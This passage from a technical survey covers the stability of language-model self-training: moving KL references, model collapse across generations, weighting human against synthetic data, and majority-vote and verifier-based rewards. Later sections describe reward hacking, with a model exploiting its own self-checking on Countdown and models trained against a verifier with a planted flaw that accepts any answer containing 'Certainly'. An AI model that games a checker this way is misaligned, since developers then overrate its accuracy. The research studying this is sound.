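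The theorem applies to any kind of policy that meets the error limit. Huang and colleagues prove that complete algorithms can meet this limit, but only for a simplified model that adjusts one layer of weights on top of fixed features, and only when the reward is a linear function of the same features. Under these assumptions, the number of gradient steps grows roughly as 1/ε³ instead of exponentially. The proofs also treat each response as a single choice, although a language model builds it one token at a time.

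The experiment is a simulation with exact gradients, not a test on a language model, and it uses a modified version of the hard question. Training with a fixed reference spent a long time on a plateau while coverage collapsed. When the reference was moved every 100 steps, coverage kept improving and the reward rose sooner.

### Moving the reference or weakening the penalty

Training for n rounds with a moving reference has the same optimum as using a fixed reference with a penalty of b/n. Ackermann and colleagues tested whether simply weakening the penalty works just as well in practice, using the task of summarizing Reddit posts. A large reward model stood in for human judges. It labelled the pairs of summaries used to train a separate reward model for the learner, and it compared the finished learner's summaries with reference summaries. The table shows how often the learner's summary won.

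| Learner | Fixed reference (%) | Moving reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5 | 82.0 |

On the smallest Pythia model, none of the fixed penalties tried matched the moving reference. Keeping the original reference but lowering the penalty to b/n in the nth interval gives each interval the same optimum as a moving reference would. This did better than a constant penalty but worse than the moving reference, so the route to the optimum evidently matters.

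Ackermann and colleagues think that the moving reference leads the learner to regions where the reward model is more accurate. The gradient was large after each move, but once the reward levelled off, both the gradient and the reward model's errors on the learner's summaries shrank. The next interval started from this region, and the new reference kept the learner near it. A penalty towards the original model that weakens over time doesn't hold the learner there. The pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because something else could have caused both changes.

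Moving the reference changes how a developer should set b. For the smallest Pythia model, Ackermann and colleagues searched values between 0.03 and 0.08 with a fixed reference and between 0.2 and 0.4 with a moving one. Longer intervals between moves generally worked better but took many more updates.

The advantage didn't carry over to a second task, following general instructions, which GPT-4.1 Nano judged. With a moving reference, models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons, against 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with a fixed one. Penalizing large gradients directly, with no reference, did best at every size (18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%).

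### When a moved reference preserves errors

Moving the reference can make an error permanent. With b = 1 and the original reference, the learner that starts at 0.4 and trains on its own majority vote stops at 0.20. If the learner is copied into the reference after each round, it falls to 0.20, then 0.08, then 0.03, just as it did without a stabilizer in the original two-answer example. The number of samples needed to see the right answer then rises from 2.5 to 31.

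Moving the reference also slows recovery. Suppose someone supplies the correct answer after those three rounds. The new optimum is 0.64 with the original reference, however far the learner has strayed, but only 0.08 with the moved one, and reaching 0.64 then takes four correctly rewarded rounds in total.

This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' theorem, because their "optimal" responses are those with the highest reward. If a wrong majority answer earns the highest reward, the theorem guarantees efficient progress towards that answer. The theorem also assumes that each response's reward stays fixed, whereas a majority vote can change as the learner changes. It guarantees progress towards correct responses only if they earn the highest reward throughout training.

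None of these experiments moved the reference of a learner training on its own votes, so the evidence about the danger is indirect. Ackermann and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the instruction task three times, each with a newly trained reward model. A moving reference slightly outperformed the gradient penalty with the most accurate reward model but did significantly worse when the reward model was weaker. In ProRL, NVIDIA dealt with the repeated answers in Run 3 by changing the reward; moving the reference alone would have made the repetitive model the new reference.

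As with weight anchors, the safeguard is to move the reference only when outside evidence supports the move. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeekMath, an earlier training recipe, replaces the reference when it retrains the reward model, which lets the developer correct the reward before setting a new anchor.

Another option is to penalize distance from the original model as well as from the moving reference, but less strongly. If the strengths are 0.2 for the original and 0.8 for the moving reference, the same algebra shows that the first round can move the log-odds by at most 1, and all rounds together by at most 1/0.2 = 5. This limit also applies when the learner is correct, but on the hard question that began at 0.01, a shift of 5 is enough to raise the probability of the right answer to 0.60.

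## Mixing human data into model-generated training data

Unlike a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, human data can add new information about what is true, because people produce it independently of the learner. It matters most when each new model trains partly on text or images that earlier models generated. Its effect depends on whether the developer keeps old data, how much new human data each generation adds, and how much weight that data gets in training.

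### How errors build up across generations

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare material, from late collapse, in which it blurs different kinds of data together until its output bears little resemblance to the original. Rare material can disappear by chance alone. Suppose a word appears three times per million words of human text, and each model trains on a million words from its predecessor. A model that learned every frequency perfectly would still leave the word out about 5% of the time. A simple word-counting model trained on a sample without the word can never produce it, and neither can its successors.

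Averages can drift too. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, discuss an example from the 2023 preprint of Shumailov and colleagues' study, in which a bell curve is repeatedly fitted to data and the data are then replaced with the same number of values drawn from the curve. The curve's spread shrinks towards zero, while its expected squared distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the mean drifting, not from the loss of rare values, so fixing one problem may not fix the other.

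In the same preprint, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and then trained successive generations on the models' own output. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose at first, then fell back and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. But later generations made new kinds of mistakes, writing things that the first model would never have produced.

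Complete collapse, where only one word is left, would take far longer. In the word-counting model, the number of generations it takes is proportional to the number of training examples times the entropy of the original text. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would take trillions of generations with web-sized datasets. Rare words are at much greater risk because they vanish first.

### Replacing old data or accumulating it

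Many early experiments replaced all the training data in every generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with accumulation, in which the original data and all later synthetic data stay in the training set. The paper analysed the difference in linear regression, where it can be calculated exactly.

Each example has d input numbers and an output equal to a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise of variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from T original examples. In each later generation, the previous model supplies outputs for the same inputs, with new noise of the same variance. The first model's expected squared error is

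V = σ²d/(T − d − 1).

Let ŵₙ be the weights that the nth model estimates and eₙ the error caused by the noise in the nth batch. Under replacement, the new model inherits all of its predecessor's error and adds its own:

ŵₙ = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ.

The errors are independent, so their variances add up to nV after n generations. Under accumulation, the first n − 1 batches together give the estimate ŵₙ₋₁, and the new batch gives ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ. All n batches count equally, so

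ŵₙ = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n.

The expected squared error is then V(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, times V.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might explain the lower error. So Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third regime that discards the old data but draws n batches from the latest model, making the training set as large as under accumulation. Its error is V(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which grows slowly but has no limit. The table gives each regime's error as a multiple of V.

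| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with a growing dataset | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

By generation 100, most of the reduction in error comes from the larger dataset, but the error stays bounded only if the old data is kept. Even then, it never falls below V. The first model's error, e₁, remains in full in every later estimate because none of the synthetic batches contains information that could correct it. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the bound to a large family of standard statistical models, provided the datasets are large.

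Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data in this experiment was model-generated. The table shows the loss (lower is better) on stories from the original collection.

| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulation | Fourth, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
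| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

With replacement, the GPT-2 model's loss was 2.39 at the fourth generation and 2.91 at the tenth. A growing synthetic dataset slowed the increase, with a loss of 2.18 at the fourth generation. When the models wrote their stories at a low sampling temperature, which favours the most likely words, the loss with replacement was much higher, at 5.82 in the fourth generation and 9.85 in the tenth. With accumulation, it was only 1.75 in the fourth.

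More training probably explains much of the fall in loss under accumulation, so the fall doesn't show that the synthetic stories added knowledge. Each model made one pass through its data, so a larger dataset meant more updates. When the GPT-2 model started with a fifth of the stories, accumulation lowered the loss by 0.28 with one pass through the data but by only 0.12 with three.

Accumulation protected image generators less well. The researchers trained variational autoencoders, an older type of generator, on photographs of celebrities. With replacement, the models ended up producing a single face. The error rose much more slowly with accumulation, but the generated faces stopped including details such as glasses. A model can evidently gradually stop producing less common features even when its average error rises only slowly. In a third experiment, on the shapes of drug molecules, error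 stayed roughly constant over eight generations of accumulation.

### Adding fresh human data in each generation

Neither regime brings in new human data after the first generation. To see what fresh data would do, suppose a model only has to estimate the average of some quantity. Each generation trains on N examples. A fraction f of them comes fresh from people, and the previous model generates the rest. Individual examples vary around their source's average with variance σ², so sampling adds σ²/N to the variance of the estimate in every generation. The model also inherits a share 1 − f of its predecessor's error. If S is the variance of the previous estimate, the new variance is

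(1 − f)²S + σ²/N.

This settles where the old and new values are equal, at

(σ²/N) / (1 − (1 − f)²).

The steady variance is 1.33 times the variance from one generation of sampling when f = 0.5, and 5.26 times when f = 0.1. When f = 0, the variance has no steady value because every generation adds another σ²/N, as in the replacement regime.

Now let the true average move by v in each generation. Call the model's lag behind the truth L. Before training, the old model is L + v behind the new truth, and the human examples close a fraction f of that gap. At the steady lag, L = (1 − f)(L + v), which gives

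L = v(1 − f)/f.

The lag is v at f = 0.5 and 9v at f = 0.1. Unlike a stronger pull towards the source model, a larger share of human data improves both stability and tracking. The drawback is the cost of collecting that data.

A developer who keeps old human data can instead average the last k human batches equally and leave out the synthetic examples. These batches are (k − 1)/2 generations old on average, so the estimate lags by (k − 1)v/2. Its variance is σ²/(kfN). With f = 0.1 and ten batches, the variance is σ²/N and the lag is 4.5v. Both are lower than when old information is passed along through synthetic data, which gives a variance of 5.26σ²/N and a lag of 9v.

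Keeping every batch makes the estimate steadier over time but slower to follow change. With human data alone, the lag grows by v/2 per generation. If synthetic examples accumulate as well, the nth generation closes only a fraction f/n of the gap, and the lag eventually grows by about v/(1 + f) per generation, or 0.91v at f = 0.1. With no new human data, as in the regime that Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested, the lag grows by the full v per generation. Their experiments couldn't show this lag because the stories, faces and molecules that defined good performance never changed.

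### Weighting human and synthetic examples

So far, each example has counted equally, whatever its source. In *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, He, Xu and Cheng (2025) calculate how much a developer can gain by weighting human and model-generated examples differently. They assume that a fresh human batch arrives in each round and that earlier human batches are no longer available, for example because privacy rules limit how long a company may keep personal data.

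Let w be the total weight on the human batch, 1 − w the weight on the synthetic one, and ρ the number of human examples divided by the number of synthetic ones. In the long run, the variance of the estimated average is

[w² + (1 − w)²ρ] / [1 − (1 − w)²]

times the variance from one human batch alone. The best constant weight is

w* = (√(ρ² + 4ρ) − ρ)/2,

and at this weight the variance is exactly w* times that of the human batch. With equal numbers of human and synthetic examples, w* is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Any weight between one third and 1 then does better than training on the new human batch alone, and a weight below one third does worse.

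Simply pooling the examples is a poor choice when 10% of the data is human. The table extends the moving-average example to different weights. Variance is in multiples of σ²/N and lag is in multiples of v.

| Weight on human data | Variance | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (all examples count equally) | 5.26 | 9.0 |
| 0.28 (lowest variance) | 2.82 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 3.70 | 1.0 |
| 1.00 (no synthetic data) | 10.00 | 0 |

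Raising the weight from 0.10 to 0.28 makes the estimate both steadier and quicker to follow change, without extra data. At 0.28, each human example counts about 3.5 times as much as a synthetic one. Raising the weight further makes the estimate follow change faster but also makes it less steady. To keep the lag within L generations of movement, the weight w must be at least 1/(1 + L), which is 0.5 for a lag of one generation.

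He, Xu and Cheng find that, when the datasets are large, the same weight is best for estimating the spread of a bell curve, for several kinds of regression, and for estimating a distribution without assuming its shape. In simulations with 100 human and 100 synthetic examples per round, errors were lowest at a weight of about 0.62. They didn't test the formula on large language models, where examples differ in value and a single weight can't suit every topic.

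Their analysis also connects synthetic data with the stabilizers that limit movement. For estimating an average, training on the previous model's output has the same effect as a squared penalty for moving away from that model. The previous model acts as a moving anchor, and the human data determine where it moves. If the human data have too little weight, the anchor no longer stabilizes the estimated spread, and the error in the spread grows without limit. With 100 synthetic examples per round, this happens when the human weight falls below about 1%.

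When the truth is fixed, a constant weight makes the error settle at a level that more rounds can't reduce, because each round discards part of what earlier human batches contributed. If the developer plans for R rounds and generates enough synthetic data, a weight chosen for that R can bring the error down roughly in proportion to (log R)/R. Keeping every human batch would reduce the error slightly faster, in proportion to 1/R. But the chosen weight has to shrink as R grows, which makes the model slower to adjust when the truth changes.

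### Bounded error and continued improvement

The accumulation results seem to conflict with Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, who conclude that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse. They also study linear regression, but with a single mixed dataset instead of a chain of models. A share p of the examples comes from a source whose weights are wrong by a fixed amount, which they summarize as c². When the total number of examples n is much larger than the number of inputs d, the test error is approximately

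σ²d/n + p²c².

More data shrink the first term but not the second, so the error eventually stops falling. They call this levelling off collapse.

With 1% synthetic data, p²c² is only 0.0001c². If σ² and c² are both 1 and there are 100 inputs, sampling error is larger than this term until the dataset reaches a million examples. With 10% synthetic data, the two are equal at 10,000 examples. A small share of synthetic data therefore mainly hurts developers who already have a lot of data and expect more of it to keep helping.

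Both results can be true because they concern different questions. The π²/6 bound limits error to a fixed multiple of the first model's error, however many generations follow. The levelling-off result is that a larger dataset stops helping if a fixed share of it comes from a source with a fixed flaw. In the accumulation model, the flaw in the synthetic data comes only from the limited size of the original dataset, so more original data would reduce it. Dohmatob and colleagues keep the flaw constant while the dataset grows. A developer with one old generator and a growing collection of mixed data is closer to their case.

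Their language-model evidence is weaker than the theorem. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on mixtures of machine-written children's stories and imitations of those stories. Even moderate shares of imitations slowed the improvement from extra data. The researchers expected improvement to level off eventually, but they observed only the slowdown.

Some of the disagreement is only about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the accumulation study, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some define it as any increase in error, others as an increase without limit, and others as the loss of rare data or a change in how fast extra data help. In one earlier experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had risen,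 while Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. A developer who needs the original quality would also call it collapse.

The papers also appear to disagree about weighting. Dohmatob and colleagues find that, as data become plentiful, the best weight on synthetic examples goes to zero, while He, Xu and Cheng always give them some weight. A small calculation shows why. Suppose human examples have a variance of 1, and a generator can supply unlimited examples whose average is wrong by 0.1. With n human examples, the best weight on the generator's average is

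(1/n) / (1/n + 0.01).

This is one half with 100 human examples and about 1% with 10,000. Synthetic data are useful when their fixed error is small compared with the sampling error in the human data. In the recursive scheme of He, Xu and Cheng, each round of human data corrects the generator, so it has no fixed error.

Repeated correction also removes the levelling off in Dohmatob and colleagues' model. If every round mixes a share p of synthetic examples with human ones, and the new model generates the next round's synthetic data, the error from the original flaw is multiplied by p² each round. With p at 0.5, five rounds reduce it from c² to c²/1,024. The remaining error is the ordinary sampling error divided by 1 − p², the same factor as in the moving-average example.

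In their simulations, however, five rounds of equal mixing did worse than training once on the human half alone. The formula of He, Xu and Cheng predicts that mixing should instead give an error one third lower than the human half alone. The discrepancy would make sense if the simulations used the same human examples in every round. Reused examples repeat the same sampling error, so averaging over rounds can't remove it, and the synthetic examples only add noise. Collecting 1,000 new examples in each of five rounds is therefore very different from showing the model the same 1,000 examples five times.

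### Selecting varied examples

Weighting requires the developer to know which examples are human. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, tried selecting examples without that information. They studied diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. When each generation trained only on the previous one's images, early models produced new images, but later ones mostly copied their training images. The training images had become tightly clustered, which made them easier to memorize. Across dataset sizes and generations, the estimated entropy of the training images, a measure of how spread out they are, correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of the distance from generated images to their nearest training images.

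One proposed remedy is to choose training images that differ widely from one another. The method starts with a random image and repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from its nearest neighbour among the images already chosen, measuring distance with features from a separate vision network. When the candidates included the original photographs and all earlier synthetic images, selection lowered a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images from 75.7 to 44.7 at the eighth generation.

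Much of the gain probably came from recovering the original photographs. In the face test, 65% of the images selected at the eighth generation were originals, compared with 12.5% under random sampling. As the synthetic images cluster together, real ones increasingly lie at the edges, where the method searches for new candidates.

However, a synthetic face can also be far from its neighbours because it is badly distorted. Shi and colleagues warn that the method can make the training set too spread out, and they offer a gentler version that accepts any image beyond a minimum distance and lowers that distance until the set is full. The gentler version did better on faces when new data replaced the old in each generation. Both versions take extra computation, and neither can recover a feature that has disappeared from every candidate. Another way to select synthetic examples is to keep only those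 that pass a checker, such as a program that verifies answers.

### When the human data contain machine output

All these calculations assume that people wrote the data counted as human, which is increasingly doubtful for text from the web. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a February 2024 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, which they put at one thousandth of all the words people produced. At that rate, a year's output would be about 36 trillion words, more than twice the 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) on which Meta trained Llama 3. But the figure is more than two years old, and it doesn't measure the share of machine text on public web pages, because most text from a chatbot stays in private conversations.

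Paying people to write or label examples doesn't guarantee human data either, because they can use a language model. The damage depends on which model they use. If a share q of a supposedly human batch comes from the learner's own previous version, the true share of human data is f(1 − q). With f = 0.1 and q = 0.3, it falls to 0.07. If all examples count equally, the steady variance then rises from 5.26 to 7.40 times σ²/N, and the lag rises from 9v to 13.3v.

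If the annotators use a different model, whose average is always wrong by b, the learner settles at an error of qb. This error doesn't depend on f or w, so collecting more data of the same kind, or weighting it more heavily, only moves the learner to the wrong value faster. The learner's estimates could still look steady, because the error comes from the data meant to correct it.

A developer may therefore have to choose between a larger batch and a cleaner one. Suppose checking each example's source would halve the batch but remove all the machine output. The human share would be 0.05, which gives a variance of 10.26σ²/N and a lag of 19v. If the contamination came from the learner itself, the larger unchecked batch would have lower variance and less lag. If it came from another model with a large consistent error, the smaller batch could be better despite its greater lag. The developer can't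 tell which case applies without tracing at least a sample of the examples to their source.

He, Xu and Cheng suggest identifying machine text with watermarks, which are statistical marks that a generator leaves in its output, and with detectors that measure how probable a text is under a language model. Watermarks help only with generators that apply them. Detectors can mistake the most predictable human writing for machine text, and discarding that writing would distort the data in a new way.

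Another option is an archive of human data from before machine text became common. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading AI companies have collected such data. An archive can preserve rare words, styles and facts that later models might lose, but it doesn't cover changes after its last entry. In the moving-average example, a learner that relies on the archive alone falls another v behind in every generation. Archived text works best for things that change slowly, such as grammar or settled history. For prices, laws or current usage, a developer needs recent human data of known origin, even if the batches are small.

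## Rewarding answers that a program can check

Recent human data are expensive and can contain undetected machine output. For some tasks, developers have a cheaper source of outside information, because a program can check answers it could not have found itself. It can run code against tests or confirm that an arithmetic expression equals a target number. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on the results of such checks. The program or model that checks the answers is called the verifier. Verifiers make mistakes, and training reinforces any wrong answers they accept.

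### Learning from a group of responses

The usual method samples several responses to one question and gives each a reward r, which is 1 if the verifier accepts the response and 0 if not. It then calculates each response's advantage:

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight responses are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

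If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. When a model solves a question 1% of the time, all eight responses will be wrong about 92% of the time. Even with 64 responses, all of them will be wrong about 53% of the time. Verifiable rewards therefore work best on questions that the model already sometimes answers correctly.

In the two-answer example, a correct verifier would push both learners towards the right answer, whether they start at 0.6 or 0.4.

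Some verifiers compare the final answer with an answer key, which somebody has to write first. A learner that trains on questions from its users will often have no key. Other verifiers need only a precise statement of the task. He et al. give the example of integration, where finding a formula for an integral can be hard but a program can test a proposed one numerically at a few points.

### Rewards from confidence and majority votes

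Without an answer key or a checking program, the developer has to go back to rewarding the model for confidence or for agreement with its own majority answer. He and colleagues call these intrinsic rewards. Their proof that the majority answer takes over also shows that the responses leading to it keep their initial relative frequencies. Training only removes the responses that led to other answers, which the paper calls sharpening, and adds no new way to solve the problem. A more general version of the analysis covers confidence rewards.

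According to the theorem, the total probability of all answers other than the majority answer eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. That rate holds only if every update reaches its optimum. With partial updates, the majority answer's share could rise every round and still level off below 1, so the theorem is a better guide to the direction of training than to its speed.

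He et al. tested five intrinsic rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, using about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on correct answers in three competition tests. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier error, reports that in one such run the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps.

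The five rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty, which measures how far the model's word probabilities are from an even spread, declined most slowly. A reward equal to the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. At a probability of 0.9 per word, a 10-word response scores 0.35 and a 100-word response scores 0.00003. The two entropy rewards average over the response instead, so the model could raise them by repeating predictable text.

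Tuning delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of responses per question, and accuracy eventually fell under nearly every setting. Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Small datasets were an exception. In runs of 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more collapsed. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorize answers to a few problems with small, local changes, whereas training on a large set changes its behaviour everywhere. In line with this, the model's KL divergence from its starting point was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

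They also trained on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was right, yet the model's scores on two competition tests had improved. A stable run can therefore make a model certain of wrong answers to its training questions. The exception is also of little use to a developer whose learner trains on a continuing stream of questions, because the total soon passes 512.

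Lin and colleagues try to catch bad questions early with TTRL-Guard, which tracks the leading answer's share of the votes on each question and how often the leading answer has changed recently. Neither measure needs labels, but neither can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one if that answer always wins by a wide margin.

A model can also check its own answers. He and colleagues tried this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed an expression and then, in response to a second prompt, judged whether it was correct. This worked much better than an entropy reward. The share of correct rewards dropped around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checking, then recovered and stayed above 50% while true accuracy kept rising. The accuracy of an instruction-tuned version rose from just over 60% to more than 80% with either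 of two checking prompts, while the untuned version improved with only one of them.

He and colleagues class this as an external reward, since checking a sum is easier than finding one. But the learner still judges its own answers, and Countdown is an unusually favourable test because a few lines of code could check each answer perfectly. The result supports using a model to check its own work where checking is easy, but provides little evidence about tasks where checking is as hard as solving.

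### Why a wrong majority can still help

Training on majority votes can improve a model even when most of the majority answers are wrong. Zuo and colleagues measured this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 AIME problems. At the start of training, the majority answer was right on only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

The gap arises because the reward depends only on whether a response matches the majority answer. Suppose 4 of 64 responses to a question are right, 11 share the same wrong answer, and the other 49 are scattered among many other wrong answers. The 11 win the vote and are wrongly rewarded, while the 4 right responses get no reward. The other 49 correctly get no reward, so 77% of the rewards are correct. Wrong answers were also scattered in this test, where the most common answer made up just 16.6% of the untrained model's responses.

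*TR-ICRL* (2026), which puts rewards in the model's prompt as messages, reports a similar gap. On the same AIME problems, 16.56% of the majority answers were right, compared with 71.71% of the rewards.

These percentages make the signal look better than it is. In the 64-response example, rewarding nothing would be correct for 60 responses, or 94%, but the model would learn nothing. Zuo and colleagues' untrained model answered about 13% of the AIME problems correctly, so rewarding nothing would have been right roughly 87% of the time, not far below 92%. When the majority answer to a question is wrong, training reinforces only wrong responses, so the useful signal has to come from other questions.

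Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain how it does in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each update to the shared parameters adds up the contributions from a batch of questions. With 64 to 128 questions per batch, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Whether training goes in the right direction therefore depends on how the errors from different questions add up.

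Suppose the correct pushes have a common component of 0.15 per question, and a quarter of the questions have wrong labels, each adding an error of size 1 in a random direction. With 16 questions, the common signal adds up to 2.4 and the errors to about 2. Random errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of their number. With 256 questions, the signal is 38.4 and the errors about 8. If the errors instead shared a component of 0.2, their total would grow as fast as the signal and stay at least a third of its size, however large the batch.

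To test this, Wilson and colleagues calculated the update that each kind of reward would produce from the same responses and compared it with the update from correct rewards. On five models, the majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the correct one, within measurement error. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. An alignment of 1 means the update points in the same direction as the correct one, and sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

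| Source of rewards | Wrong rewards (%) | Alignment with correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 0.997 |
| Correct rewards, some flipped at random | 20.4 | 1.011 |
| Correct rewards, some flipped according to response length | 9.7 | 0.773 |
| Correct rewards, more flipped according to length | 20.4 | 0.287 |
| Correct rewards, still more flipped according to length | 31.4 | −0.129 |

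A shared pattern of errors therefore does far more damage than the same number of random ones. Majority-vote errors behaved like random errors because they were specific to each question. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

Votes were only a partial substitute for correct answers. After 20 updates on Qwen3-4B-Base, majority-vote accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% when rewards were based on votes, and to 84.5% when they were based on correct answers. The votes also had to come from the current model. Labels from a frozen copy of the original model were nearly as accurate but reproduced much less of the update that correct answers would give, so a developer can't stabilize this method just by freezing the labeller.

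This doesn't necessarily contradict He and colleagues' finding that voting eventually collapses, because twenty updates are too few for most of the collapses they saw. Wilson and colleagues also found that, over nine updates, errors from successive updates had begun to align slightly, so they accumulated somewhat faster than random errors would.

The two studies give conflicting advice about data. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh, varied questions so that errors cancel, while He and colleagues found small, repeated sets safest. Batch size may explain part of the conflict. In Wilson and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, the common signal began to dominate at about 40 to 50 questions per batch, and He and colleagues compared dataset sizes with batches of 32. In He and colleagues' tests, however, changing the batch settings affected when the collapse came but did not prevent it. Either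 way, a developer who trains on votes should plan for a short run.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong vote: the model's most common answer may be wrong, or a small sample may miss that answer. Taking more samples can make a vote more reliable, but it fixes only the second problem.

### Using a proof to check the majority answer

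*JURY-RL* (2026) describes a method that uses Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs, to verify the majority answer to each question, so only one answer per question needs a proof. If the proof succeeds, the method rewards the responses that gave that answer. If the result is inconclusive, it gives the responses substitute rewards that average zero, which keeps training stable without treating the majority answer as correct.

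The two-answer example shows the benefit, if we assume a perfect proof check and ignore the substitute rewards. A learner that gives the right answer with probability 0.4 usually proposes the wrong one. The proof then fails, and the learner stays at 0.4 instead of falling. With 8 samples, the right answer wins the vote by luck about three times in ten, and then the proof succeeds and the learner improves. With 64 samples, the right answer wins only about one vote in twenty, so a more reliable vote would slow this learner's recovery.

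Gupta and Joshi report that this method matched training with correct answers across nine tests for three models. In one case the averages were 35.40 and 35.56. Yet only 84.5% of the answers that passed the check were right. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original question, so a valid proof can support a wrong answer if the translation into formal language changes the meaning.

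Even a weak verifier can help if its results aren't treated as final. The calculation check that Liao and colleagues use to weight votes had a precision of only 25% to 39%. According to Gupta and Joshi, training with the weighted votes still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, but discarding every response that failed the check did harm.

### Random verifier errors

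Let p be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and n the false-negative rate, the share of right responses that it rejects. If errors strike at random, a right response earns 1 − n on average and a wrong one earns p. Subtracting the group average removes anything that both have in common, so what drives learning is the difference between them:

(1 − n) − p = 1 − p − n.

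If a checker accepts wrong responses with probability p = 0.10 and rejects right ones with probability n = 0.14, right responses earn 0.86 on average and wrong ones 0.10, a difference of 0.76. When a quarter of the responses are right, their average distance above the group mean falls from 0.75 to 0.57, and wrong responses sit 0.19 below the mean instead of 0.25. Training still favours right answers but needs about a third more updates to make the same progress. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes these figures somewhat. If p + n equals 1, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if p + n is greater than 1, training favours wrong answers.

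Even a positive signal can be very noisy on hard questions. If only 1% of responses are right, the same verifier accepts about eleven wrong responses for every right one. The average update is still in the right direction, but it takes many samples to average out the noise.

Real error rates depend on the verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers almost never accept wrong answers but reject 7% to 14% of right ones on average. On a standard set of mathematics problems, one rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers (p = 0) and rejected 10.4% of right ones (n = 0.104), giving a signal of about 0.90. A language model acting as judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers (p = 0.336) and rejected 16.2% of right ones (n = 0.162), giving a signal of 0.50.

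Models can tolerate a lot of random error, but not always as much as the formula suggests. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves a signal of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, even though that leaves a higher signal of 0.4. In another study, false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same overall signal.

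### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The formula treats p and n as fixed, but p can rise during training. If the verifier accepts any response that contains a certain word, for example, the model can learn to use that word. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors of this kind in an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained models for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table shows accuracy on new sums.

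| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base (%) | OLMo3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Always correct | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
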